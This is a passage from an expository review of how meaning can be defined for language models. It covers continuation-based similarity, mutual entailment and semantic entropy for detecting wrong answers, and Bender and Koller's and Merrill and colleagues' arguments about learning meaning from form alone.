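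This is not a distance in the mathematical sense, because going from one text to another through a third can be shorter than going directly. For example, if there are only two possible continuations, and three texts give the first one probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the direct distance between the first and third texts is 2.20, but the distances through the second add up to only 1.79. This happens because the distance for each pair of texts is computed over its own mix of continuations. Liu and colleagues also tried the Hellinger distance, which doesn't have this problem, and the correlation with human ratings on one benchmark fell only from 70.6 to 69.7.

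### Words, use and machine states

The idea goes back to 1954, when the linguist Zellig Harris proposed that expressions that occur in similar surroundings have similar meanings. This is called the distributional hypothesis. For example, in a large collection of text, the words that occur near "dog" and near "puppy" overlap far more with each other than with the words near "Tuesday". Earlier programs used counts of nearby words, or learned lists of numbers that reflect those counts. According to *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026), distributional information is in a sense all that pre-training makes directly available to a model.

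Counting works for words but not for most sentences, because few long sentences occur twice. A language model avoids this problem because it scores continuations even for sentences nobody has written before.

By itself, the distributional hypothesis only makes distribution a guide to meaning. It could be true even if meanings were truth conditions, because people who describe similar situations tend to use similar words. Liu and colleagues go further and, drawing on Wittgenstein's use theory, identify a text's meaning for a model with the scores the model gives to possible continuations. This definition only partly fits use theories. In Horwich's version, the use of "red" includes accepting "that is red" in front of red things, which continuations don't capture. Brandom's version requires a distinction between correct and incorrect use, but a model trained on people's writing also gives high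 scores to common mistakes.

Automata theory provides a cleaner precedent. A machine that reads strings of a's and b's and accepts those with an even number of a's doesn't need to remember whether it read "ab" or "baaa", because exactly the same additions lead to acceptance after either one. Grouping strings by their acceptable continuations gives two classes, and the smallest machine that accepts these strings has two states. The Myhill–Nerode theorem generalises this match between classes and states to every language that a finite machine can recognise. If a model's scores were all 0 or 1, the meanings of its acceptable texts would be the states of such a minimal machine, though it might have infinitely many states.

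Researchers in other fields have defined the same grouping. *Agentic Information Theory* (2025) describes the "causal states" of a random process. Each state groups all pasts that give the same prediction of the future. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) presents a way to train models to form a "belief state", a summary of the text so far that predicts the rest as well as the full text does.

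*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) used the Myhill–Nerode theorem to test models that predict moves in the board game Othello. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, after which the same moves are legal, so a good model should treat those sequences as equivalent. On this test, scored from 0 to 1, a model trained on artificial games got 0.98 and a model trained on championship games got 0.00. A model's continuations can therefore be a poor guide to whether two sequences are equivalent, even in a game where equivalence is well defined.

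### Texts as a category

Two years before Liu and colleagues, Bradley, Terilla and Vlassopoulos (2021), in *An enriched category theory of language*, worked out a similar definition in pure mathematics. Category theory studies objects through the arrows between them. Here the objects are texts, and an arrow runs from $x$ to every text $y$ that contains it, labelled with the probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ that $y$ extends $x$. In their illustration, the arrow from "red" to "red firetruck" has the label 0.02, and the one to "red idea" has 0.00001. The meaning of $x$ is the function

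$$h^x(c) = \begin{cases} \pi(c \mid x) & \text{if } c \text{ contains } x \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The Yoneda lemma, a theorem in category theory, guarantees that replacing texts with these functions preserves all the relations between the texts. This justifies characterizing a text by its relations to other texts. But the lemma holds for every category, including one built from random strings, so it can't show that the functions represent meaning.

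The construction adds a way to combine meanings. In the simplest case, the meaning of "red or blue" takes the larger of the functions for "red" and "blue" at each text, and "red and blue" takes the smaller. The construction also includes an implication that depends on context. Bradley and colleagues suggest that "red" implies "blue" in the context of "French flag" if every text containing both "French flag" and "red" also contains "blue".

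That condition is very strict, and "The French flag has a red stripe" fails it. The example still fails when probabilities are added, because the formula takes the lowest value of a ratio over all texts, and one possible counterexample makes that value zero. Liu and colleagues' distance is an average over likely continuations, so a single odd text hardly affects it.

*The magnitude of categories of texts enriched by language models* (2025) constructs the probabilities from a particular model, which Bradley and colleagues did not do. It does so by allowing only extensions to the right, the direction in which language models write. Taking negative logarithms turns the probabilities into one-way distances. For example, the distance from "red" to "red firetruck" is 3.9, and the distance from "red" to "red idea" is 11.5. The distance from either phrase back to "red" is infinite, because neither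 can be extended to give just "red".

### How closely the distance matched human ratings

Liu and colleagues tested their distance on seven sets of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. They report rank correlations multiplied by 100, so 100 means the model and the people ranked the pairs in the same order. The average was 65.7 for Falcon-7B and 66.6 for LLaMA-33B, both open models from 2023 that had only been pre-trained. The best of the simpler methods on Falcon-7B, which measures how likely one sentence is to follow the other, reached 47.5. It works less well because people seldom follow a sentence with a paraphrase of it. SimCSE-BERT, an encoder with special training for comparing sentences, reached 76.3.

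*TextME* (2026) reports an average of 90.4 for the embedding model Qwen3-Embed-4B on six of the seven sets, where Falcon-7B had averaged 64.4. Embedding models are therefore the better choice for simply measuring similarity. The Falcon-7B result still matters because nobody had trained that model to compare sentences.

It also conflicts with the view of Soatto and colleagues that a pre-trained model contains no meanings. Tian Yu Liu and Stefano Soatto co-wrote both papers. The argument in the earlier one is that there is nothing to predict after the end of a sentence. But a full stop is not an end-of-text marker, and in ordinary documents every sentence except the last is followed by another. Pre-training therefore teaches a model a great deal about what follows complete sentences.

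Scores on the similarity ratings differ too little between LLaMA-13B and its fine-tuned versions to support the claim that meaning enters with fine-tuning. If it did, the fine-tuned models should also do better on these ratings. LLaMA-13B averaged 65.3 after pre-training alone. Vicuna-13B, its instruction-tuned version, averaged 65.1, and StableVicuna-13B, which was also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, averaged 65.9.

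The earlier tests by Soatto and colleagues don't count against this, because they concerned preferences between answers. Liu and colleagues avoid the wider dispute and call their scores a "syntactic meaning representation". Theories of denotation address whether anything learned from text alone can amount to more than that.

### Why containment runs backwards

Liu and colleagues predict that "Cody, the neighbour's dog, is barking" has more continuations than "A dog is barking", which it entails. One would expect it to have fewer, since whatever is compatible with Cody barking is compatible with a dog barking. The sentence about Cody also has the smaller set of possible worlds, because a dog barks in every world in which Cody barks, but Cody doesn't bark in every world in which a dog barks.

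Liu and colleagues argue that everything that follows from "A dog is barking" also follows from the sentence about Cody, which has further consequences, such as that the neighbour has a dog. "A dog is barking" would therefore have the smaller set of continuations if a sentence's continuations were exactly its consequences. But the two sets differ, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. "The dog's name is Spot" goes well after "A dog is barking" but badly after the sentence about Cody. The prediction holds only if consequences are common enough among continuations to outweigh such cases.

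Entailed sentences may be unlikely continuations, because speakers who follow the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims avoid saying what their hearers can already infer. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) proves that, if all speakers behave like this, one can recover entailments from a perfect model's sentence probabilities, with lower probabilities indicating entailment. But when *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024) applied the test to real models, higher probabilities indicated entailment on many benchmarks. This favours Liu and colleagues, and suggests that people spell out consequences more often than the idealised theory allows.

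Containment never holds exactly between two sets of scores, so Liu and colleagues measure how far each sentence is from it. For every sampled continuation, they take the lower of the two scores, and they treat the sentence whose scores are closer to these minimums as the entailed one. They use the same pool of continuations for both sentences, so this means that the sentence that gives the pool the higher average log score entails the other.

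With Falcon-7B, the test gave the right direction of entailment for 65.7% of sentence pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. (The model's similarity score is the same number by coincidence.) Without a control for length, I think this margin is weak evidence that the test detects entailment. A detailed sentence may predict the pool better just because it is detailed, and in the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus used here, the entailed sentence is usually the shorter one. Liu and colleagues don't report the obvious baseline of always guessing that the longer sentence entails the shorter.

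For single words, containment should run in the intuitive direction, with the contexts of the narrower word lying inside those of the broader one. For example, "animal" can usually replace "dog" in "The dog is barking". Falcon-7B got the direction right for 68% of word pairs, but there were only 166 pairs, and the best and worst of the four models differed by nine pairs.

Ordinary embeddings can represent direction, although Liu and colleagues present it as something they can't. Direction is lost in the usual comparison by cosine, which gives the same result in both orders. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026), probes of models' internal states lost only 0.07 to 0.09 in accuracy on hypernymy, the relation of a broader word to a narrower one, when the order of the words was reversed. Models are less reliable when they have to state the relation. *Evaluating Semantic Relation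 Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs* (Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka, 2026) gave models pairs of dictionary-style definitions in both orders, and the models' answers on hypernymy were often inconsistent.

### Differences that are not differences in what is said

"The glass is half full" and "The glass is half empty" have the same truth conditions, but an offer of a refill is more likely to follow the second. The definition therefore gives them different meanings, as a use theory should. It also distinguishes "Two and two make four" from "Every triangle has three sides", although these too have the same truth conditions.

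This definition wrongly treats everything else that affects the next few words as meaning too. "He died" and "He kicked the bucket" report the same event, but the second is more likely to lead into a joke. The problem is worse for translations. A model will normally continue "Schnee ist weiß" in German and give English continuations very low scores, so "Snow is white" may be closer to an unrelated English sentence than to its translation.

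Even punctuation affects meaning under this definition, because it changes the likely continuations. "The dog ate the bone" may continue as the same sentence if it has no full stop, but a new sentence begins if it has one. Liu and colleagues added missing full stops before comparing sentences, and without this step Falcon-7B's average score fell from 65.7 to 60.1. They found a similar effect with LLaVA, a model that also accepts images. It tends to describe a picture but continue a caption, so a picture and its caption differ in meaning by this definition.

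Exact sameness of meaning is therefore almost useless under this definition. Yang (2024), in *Entropy, Thermodynamics and the Geometrization of the Language Model*, conjectures that in an "intelligent" model every sentence has its own distribution, separated by a gap from all the others. Storer and Zimmerman (2026), in *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement*, hold that no two distinct contexts mean the same to a language model, because every token influences the rest. On either view, even "Pass the catsup" and "Pass the ketchup" could be close in meaning but not identical.

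One remedy is to restrict the continuations. When Liu and colleagues added "This sentence implies" to the end of each text, LLaMA-13B's average rose from 65.3 to 77.8. The added words steer the model towards consequences and away from jokes and refills, which makes the definition look less like a use theory and more like Brandom's inferential role theory, but somebody has to choose those words. Another option is to compare texts by the images that an image generator produces from them, as *Conjuring Semantic Similarity* (2024) does. This might well make the two sentences about the glass come out as similar, since the same picture could illustrate both.

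One can also group the continuations before comparing them, so that "Refill?" and "Would you like some more?" count as one. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) does this with a map, fixed in advance, from strings to the scientific states they describe. The map removes differences in wording, but whoever makes it must already know which strings mean the same thing.

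### Paraphrases and newer models

More recent work has tested how newer models respond to paraphrases, but with measures other than this distance. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested 42 models on 30 open-ended requests, each in several wordings, and collected 20 responses to every version. Responses to different wordings were only 0.04 less similar than responses to the same wording. This small difference is consistent with the definition, but models that give much the same answer every time would also produce it. Comparing answers to unrelated requests would show how much of the similarity is due to meaning.

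Other results are less favourable. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), annotators rated the equivalence of reworded instructions at 76 out of 100 on average, yet models acting as judges agreed poorly with their own verdicts when the wording changed. *Position* (2026) states more generally that leading models often change their output when a rewording preserves the meaning, and proposes training them not to. These findings are compatible with the more favourable ones, because a small shift in probabilities can reverse a verdict while barely changing a long answer.

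*Position* treats this inconsistency as a fault in the model, but the definition doesn't allow that. If a text's meaning for a model is defined as the model's scores, then two instructions with different scores have different meanings for that model, and scoring them differently is not a mistake. A use theorist would want to say that the model has misunderstood one of them, but that requires a standard outside the model, such as the continuations that competent speakers would accept.

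A reward can also serve as the standard for which differences between histories matter. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) starts from the fact that a pre-trained model distinguishes some histories whose differences don't affect the reward in later training. It tests whether exchanging two such histories changes the model's decision. This standard is principled, but it depends on the task. "Half full" and "half empty" may call for different decisions from a bartender, but they don't from someone measuring the water.

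## Same meaning as mutual entailment, and its use to detect wrong answers

If a chatbot answers the same question with "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", it has given one answer three times. *Semantic Uncertainty*, by Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar, proposed that two answers mean the same if each entails the other in the context of the question. The paper used this rule to measure semantic entropy, which is how much a model's answers vary in meaning. A model that keeps changing its answer is probably guessing, so high semantic entropy should be a warning that the answer is wrong.

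The rule includes the question because "Paris" by itself isn't a statement, so it entails nothing. As a reply to "What is the capital of France?", it entails "The capital of France is Paris."

### From ten answers to one number

The program samples several answers to the question, typically ten. It takes them one at a time and compares each with the first member of every group formed so far. An entailment classifier, a small model trained to label a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neither, checks whether the two answers entail each other. If they do, the new answer joins that group. An answer that fits no group starts a new one. A general-purpose language model with a suitable prompt can replace the classifier.

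The program then adds up the probabilities of the answers $s$ in each group $c$ and computes the entropy over groups:

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x), \qquad SE(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x) \log P(c \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the question. If a company doesn't reveal its model's probabilities, the share of sampled answers in each group can stand in for $P(c \mid x)$.

Suppose a model gives ten differently worded answers to "What is the capital of Australia?". Six of them amount to Canberra, three to Sydney and one to Melbourne. The semantic entropy is

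$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.90$$

nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. The entropy over the ten strings is $\ln 10$, or about 2.30 nats, which tells a user only that no wording occurred twice. It would be 2.30 even if all ten answers said Canberra. The 0.90 is more useful. It means that the answers are about as spread out as if the model were choosing evenly among 2.5 meanings, since $e^{0.90}$ is about 2.5. If all ten answers said Canberra, it would be zero.

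Neither number identifies the right answer. With six answers for Sydney and three for Canberra, the semantic entropy would still be 0.90.

The measured entropy also depends on how many answers are sampled and at what temperature. A model that spread its answers evenly over 20 meanings would have a semantic entropy of 3.00, but an estimate from ten answers can't exceed 2.30. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) proposes a correction based on an estimate of how many meanings there are. At a temperature near zero, a model gives almost the same answer every time, even if that answer is wrong. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar found that at 1.5, many answers were nonsense and the classifier judged only 61% of pairs correctly, compared with over 92% at lower temperatures. According to *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering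 via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, entropy is a better guide to errors when the temperature is tuned than when it is left at a customary value.

### The first experiments

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar tested the idea on OPT, a family of open models from 2022. When the largest model they used got a trivia question wrong, its ten answers had 3.89 different meanings on average, compared with 1.89 when it got the question right.

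A larger study followed in *Nature*, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024). It aimed to detect what the researchers call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when they repeatedly asked a model the same question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes the wrong one.

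Farquhar and colleagues asked six open models of the time 400 questions from each of five datasets. The questions covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences and school mathematics, and some came from Google searches. Some datasets supply a passage that contains the answer, but they left these passages out because the models would have made too few mistakes with them. They computed the entropy from ten answers that each model gave to each question at temperature 1. Each model also gave one answer at temperature 0.1, which GPT-4 marked as right or wrong. GPT-3.5 judged entailment between the answers.

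They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy scored 0.790. Entropy over strings scored 0.691, asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal states scored 0.687. The comparison with string entropy matters most for the definition, because the two entropies differ mainly in the grouping by meaning.

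Farquhar and colleagues split longer texts into claims before testing them, since two biographies of the same person can differ just because one starts with the family and the other with the career. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people, split these into 150 claims (45 of them false), and turned each claim into questions that it would answer. They then computed the entropy of GPT-4's new answers to those questions. This predicted false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

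### Weaker results in 2026

Semantic entropy has done worse in more recent comparisons. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 ways of detecting errors on four small open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. On question answering, semantic entropy scored between 0.59 and 0.66. The perplexity of a single answer, which takes no extra sampling, scored higher on every model, between 0.67 and 0.76. It used only five sampled answers per question, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2024, but all the methods that needed samples used the same five.

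A variant that needs less computation uses a probe trained to predict semantic entropy from the model's internal states during a single answer. In the same comparison, this probe matched semantic entropy on one model and beat it on the other three, scoring up to 0.81. This is surprising, because the probe was trained only to predict semantic entropy. Perhaps entropy estimated from five samples is so noisy that a prediction of it is more reliable, or perhaps the probe also picks up other signs of error.

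Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, blame the entailment classifier. They collected pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris.", and the classifiers gave these pairs an average similarity of only 0.29. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) avoids entailment by comparing answers with general-purpose embeddings, but these can give high similarity scores to answers that differ in meaning. When Hoche and colleagues changed only the key fact in a correct answer, a general-purpose encoder still gave the two versions a similarity of 0.91.

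They trained their own encoder instead, and gave it the question along with each answer. For training, they treated two correct answers to a question as having the same meaning, and a correct and an incorrect answer as having different meanings. Replacing the classifier with this encoder raised the average score of semantic entropy from 0.610 to 0.726 over 18 combinations of model and dataset, and the comparisons took about a thirtieth of the time. Although the training relied on knowing which answers were true, the trained encoder also grouped identical false answers together, so it had learned something closer to sameness of meaning than to truth.

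For very short answers, a program may not need to test entailment. In *Anchor and Check* (2026), replacing a plain comparison of strings with an entailment test lowered the scores on two sets of factual questions by 1.1 to 2.6 points out of 100. Of 200 pairs that the test had merged, 8% clearly differed in meaning. Classifiers therefore merge different answers as well as split paraphrases. Long texts are harder still, and *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) reports that mutual entailment found too few matches among free-form decisions in simulated military crises to distinguish one model from another.

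These failures show a problem with the classifiers more than with the definition. "It is Paris" and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris" entail each other as answers to the question, and a better classifier would label them that way.

### When the groups depend on the order

Real mutual entailment is transitive, so it yields the same groups whatever order the answers come in. A classifier's verdicts may not be transitive, in which case the groups can depend on the order. Suppose the question is when a shop opened, and the answers are "the early 1990s", "around 1993" and "the mid-1990s". A lenient classifier might match the second answer with each of the others but not match the first with the third. If "around 1993" comes first, both other answers join its group, and the entropy is zero. If "the early 1990s" comes first, "around 1993" joins it and "the mid-1990s" starts a second group,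 which gives an entropy of 0.64.

*HEDGE* (2025) removes the dependence on order by merging all answers connected by a chain of matches, even if the answers at the two ends have little in common. These three answers then always form one group.

Even a perfect judge of entailment wouldn't settle how much detail matters. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. The model sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998, either of which would satisfy most people who ask. But the date entails the year and not the reverse, so the answers fell into two groups and the model appeared uncertain.

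For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule: two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This groups the date with the year. But the looser rule isn't transitive, even with a perfect judge, because "1998" matches both "1 October 1998" and "15 March 1998", which contradict each other. The rule is a practical test of whether answers are compatible, but it doesn't define sameness of meaning.

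### Consistent mistakes

A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it every time. Its answers then form one group, so their semantic entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and do not aim to detect such errors.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied these errors separately. They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 sampled answers and the model's main answer all entailed one another. Semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors. The selection almost guarantees the low scores, because errors with the lowest possible entropy can't rank above correct answers. More importantly, as models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly while the number of other errors fell, so the errors that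 semantic entropy misses make up a larger share of the total in larger models.

Reasoning at length before answering may make this worse. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, keeping everything else the same. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. On one set of mathematics problems, the probability rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model. The models also made fewer mistakes with reasoning on, so this is not an argument against reasoning.

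The problem also affects larger models and other tasks. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) tested coding agents on 50 tasks and found that GPT-5 was consistently wrong on 19 and Llama 4 on 33. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) gives an example of three faulty programs that behave identically, so their semantic entropy is zero.

Asking a second model helps detect wrong answers, because different models tend to make different mistakes. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Hamidieh et al. (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, add the disagreement between models to the variation within one model, and find that this flags many confident failures. The method can't detect a misconception that all the models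 share.

None of this counts against defining sameness of meaning as mutual entailment. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and "Australia's capital is Sydney" mean the same, and anyone can see this without looking up the capital. A definition that required checking the facts would be worse. But both sentences are false, so it is a mistake to treat agreement in meaning as proof of truth.

### Inferential role

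The rule fits inferential role theories such as Brandom's, which explain a sentence's meaning by the inferences that connect it to other sentences. The simplest example is the word "and". Anyone who infers "It is cold and wet" from "It is cold" and "It is wet", and infers each of those from the combined sentence, seems to know everything about what "and" means.

Two sentences have the same inferential role exactly when each entails the other, so two checks can replace the infinitely many needed to compare their full roles. Suppose A and B entail each other. Whatever follows from A also follows from B, because B entails A and entailment is transitive. Likewise, whatever entails A also entails B. The same holds with A and B swapped, so they have the same role. Conversely, if the same sentences follow from A and B, then each entails the other, because every sentence entails itself.

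But mutual entailment fits truth-conditional theories just as well, because two sentences entail each other exactly when they are true in the same circumstances. It therefore also fails to separate "Two and two make four" from "Every triangle has three sides". An inferentialist could reply that only inferences competent speakers would readily draw should count, and nobody would infer the fact about triangles from the sum. That separates the two sentences but gives up transitivity, because each step of a long proof can be obvious even when the inference from its first line to its last is not.

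Background knowledge causes another difficulty. If someone asks where the Louvre is, "in Paris" and "in the capital of France" entail each other only if we may assume that Paris is the capital. If such facts count as premises, what a sentence means depends on what people believe, and two people with different beliefs may never mean quite the same thing. If they don't count, we need a way to separate facts about meaning from facts about the world, and the philosopher W. V. Quine argued in 1951 that nobody had found a principled one. Semantic entropy partly avoids the problem because all the answers come from one model and one judge compares them. Farquhar and colleagues advise care when comparing very different models and contexts.

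Brandom's theory concerns the inferences that speakers themselves make and hold one another to. In this use of semantic entropy, the answering model supplies only the answers, and a separate classifier judges whether they entail one another. A low semantic entropy therefore doesn't show that the answering model would infer one of its answers from another. Using the answering model as the judge would partly test this.

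Mutual entailment also doesn't determine what the shared meaning is. "The cup is to the left of the plate" entails "The plate is to the right of the cup". If everyone swapped the words "left" and "right", this inference and all others like it would still hold, but each word would refer to the opposite side. Many inferential role theorists therefore add rules that link sentences to perception and action, such as a rule for when to say "left" on seeing a cup. An entailment classifier whose only input is text has no such rules.

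If "half" means exactly half, "The glass is half full" and "The glass is half empty" entail each other, so they have the same meaning under this definition, as they do under a theory of truth conditions. A broader inferential role theory could give them different meanings, because it can also count conclusions that are only probable. For example, most of McKenzie and Nelson's participants concluded from "half empty" that the glass had been full earlier.

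The difference could matter to a user who asks a chatbot whether anybody has been drinking from a glass. If five of its ten answers are "It's half empty" and five are "It's half full", a perfect judge of entailment would put all ten in one group and the entropy would be zero, even though only the "half empty" answers suggest that somebody has.

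## Meaning as denotation, and whether text alone can reveal it

Mutual entailment can show that two sentences mean the same, but not what either of them is about. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on text has no way to learn the rest. They take form to be the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning to be a relation between form and something outside language:

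$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

$E$ is the set of expressions and $I$ the set of communicative intents, the purposes for which people speak. The relation contains the pair $(e, i)$ if people can use $e$ to evoke $i$. Understanding is getting from $e$ to $i$, as you do when you hear "Open the window!" and realise that the speaker wants the window open.

Expressions also have a standing meaning, which stays the same from one use to the next. Listeners combine it with what they know about the situation to work out the intent. If a photographer asks you to "do a Napoleon", for example, you have to infer that you should put a hand inside your coat. Bender and Koller don't choose between theories of standing meaning, but they require it to have some connection to the world, such as a way of checking whether a sentence is true. Pre-training text contains only expressions, not the intents paired with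 them, so they conclude that no amount of it can teach a model the relation between the two.

### The octopus and the Java programs

In their best-known thought experiment, two people on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus that is good at detecting statistical patterns taps the cable and learns to predict one person's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers in that person's place. The octopus handles small talk well, but when the other islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it can only send something like "Cool idea, great job!" When she is running from a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it cannot give useful advice.

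Bender and Koller conclude from the story that the octopus could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects, and that its replies would sooner or later give it away. The second conclusion is much less secure, because it depends on what people had sent through the cable. The octopus heard two people chatting, whereas a language model's training text includes survival guides and descriptions of coconuts. Bender and Koller reply that quantity doesn't matter, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many answers. But the octopus can do more than memorise, since in their own story it notices that some words occur in similar contexts and treats them as interchangeable.

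Bender and Koller also considered programs that learn to translate between two languages from separate texts in each, with no translated examples. If these programs became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, they would conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding, so good performance alone would not change their minds.

In a second thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagine training a language model on all the Java code on GitHub, with no record of what the programs do when run, and then asking it to run one. They take the meaning of a program to be the function from its inputs to its outputs, which the code does not state. Colleagues objected that public code includes unit tests, short pieces of code that check other code. A test such as `assert square(3) == 9` gives both an input and its output. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner could get partial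 grounding from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

### Denotation and the assertion oracle

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked how much a learner could get out of such tests if it had as many as it wanted. They write

$$[\![e \mid \kappa]\!]$$

for the denotation of the expression $e$ in the context $\kappa$, which consists of the text before and after it. In the program `x = 2; print(x + 6)`, the denotation of `x + 6` is 8. If the program starts with `x = 3` instead, it is 9.

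This definition is related to the truth-conditional theory of meaning. A sentence's denotation in one context is its truth value there, and its truth values across all contexts correspond roughly to its truth conditions. But a context here contains only text, so the surrounding words must determine what "the dog" stands for, regardless of which dog is in the room. The definition therefore suits self-contained programs better than conversations.

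The learner can consult an assertion oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers any question about whether two expressions have the same denotation in a context:

$$\aleph(e, e' \mid \kappa) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } [\![e \mid \kappa]\!] = [\![e' \mid \kappa]\!] \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

After finitely many questions, the learner must produce a representation of each expression. A second program, which can't consult the oracle, then takes two of these representations and a context, and decides whether the two expressions have the same denotation in that context. If it is right for every pair of expressions in every context, the learner has emulated the language. To emulate a class of languages, a single learner must emulate every language in it.

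Even perfect emulation would fall short of what Bender and Koller ask for, because the oracle reveals only which denotations are equal. If the numerals in a language of sums stood for different kinds of fruit instead of numbers, one kind for each number, the oracle's answers would all stay the same. Merrill and colleagues accept that a system with only text cannot understand meaning if that requires identifying objects in the world, but they ask whether it can at least emulate understanding.

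### Languages that a learner can emulate

A language is strongly transparent if each expression has the same denotation in every context where it is valid. Sums are strongly transparent, since "2+6" denotes 8 wherever it occurs. Programs with variables aren't, and neither is English, because the denotation of words like "it" and "here" depends on context.

Theorem 1 states that a single learner can emulate all strongly transparent languages. The proof describes what the learner does with an expression:

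1. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, with shorter strings first.
2. For each string, it asks the oracle whether the string and the expression have the same denotation when they stand alone.
3. At the first yes, it stops and returns that string's position in the order.

The search always ends, because the expression itself is somewhere in the order. In the language of sums, the searches for "2+6" and "4+4" both stop at "8", so these expressions get the same number, while the search for "2+7" stops at "9" and gives a different one. Two expressions get the same number exactly when they have the same denotation on their own. Under strong transparency, they then have the same denotation in every context that allows both. The second program only has to check whether two numbers are equal.

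This learner would be too slow to be practical. With an alphabet of 12 symbols, there are more than 60 billion strings of up to ten symbols, and the learner might have to query most of them to process one ten-symbol expression.

### Why a variable can defeat the learner

Theorem 2 concerns a class of languages made of tiny programs. Each language has its own secret number. Every program defines a function that checks whether a visible number $n$ is less than the secret number. The program then prints either the function's result or the word "True". In one language the secret number is infinity, so the function always returns True.

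Imagine that a learner faces the language with infinity. It asks whether the function's result equals True when $n$ is 1, 5 and 100, gets three yeses and stops. It would have got the same answers if the secret number had been 101:

| Visible number $n$ | Result if the secret number is 101 | Result if it is infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True |
| 5 | True | True |
| 100 | True | True |
| 101 | False | True |

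Since the answers are the same, the learner produces the same representations for both languages. The second program then gives the same result for both when $n$ is 101, which is wrong for one of them. More questions don't help, because whatever the largest $n$ the learner tries, the language whose secret number is one higher fits all the answers. The learner can't ask for the secret number directly either, because the programs use it only in this comparison. So no learner can emulate the whole class. Merrill and colleagues compare the secret number to a cryptographic key, since anyone who knows it can run every program.

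The proof is correct, but it depends on including the language for infinity. Without it, a learner could try 0, 1, 2 and so on until the answer changed, and it would always find the secret number. Even with infinity included, a learner that could revise its answer could assume infinity until it saw a False and then work out the number. It would end up right about every language in the class, though it might never be able to confirm that its answer was final. Theorem 2 therefore only rules out learners that have to stop and can't revise their answer.

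The definition also allows no mistakes. A learner that settled on infinity when the secret number was 101 would still be right about every program with $n$ up to 100, and if nobody wrote programs with larger numbers, the error would never matter. For future work, Merrill and colleagues suggest a definition that tolerates some errors. They also point out that the task becomes easy if $n$ has an upper limit. The learner can test the middle of the range, discard the half that the answer rules out, and repeat, which takes at most 20 questions if $n$ can't exceed a million.

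Merrill and colleagues don't prove anything about natural languages, although they expect them to be harder to emulate than code. They sketch an English version, in which a text mentions an unspecified number and then states that some other number is less than it. People can't do any better. If a friend has a number in mind and tells you only whether the numbers you name are below it, you can never establish that it is infinite, but nobody would conclude from this that you don't understand "less than".

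Mixing authors creates a different problem, which doesn't depend on when the learner stops. Merrill and colleagues consider an oracle that answers yes if at least one author would give two sentences the same truth value, and they count a sentence as true if at least one author believes it. If two authors both reject "The shop is open" and "The shop is busy", the oracle answers yes, and both sentences count as false. If the second author instead accepts "The shop is busy", the oracle still answers yes because of the first author, but only "The shop is open" counts as false. The learner can't distinguish these situations, however many questions it asks. Text on the internet is much more like this mix of authors than like a set of consistent programs. However, real text also shows how often people say things, which this oracle leaves out.

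### Models trained on logic

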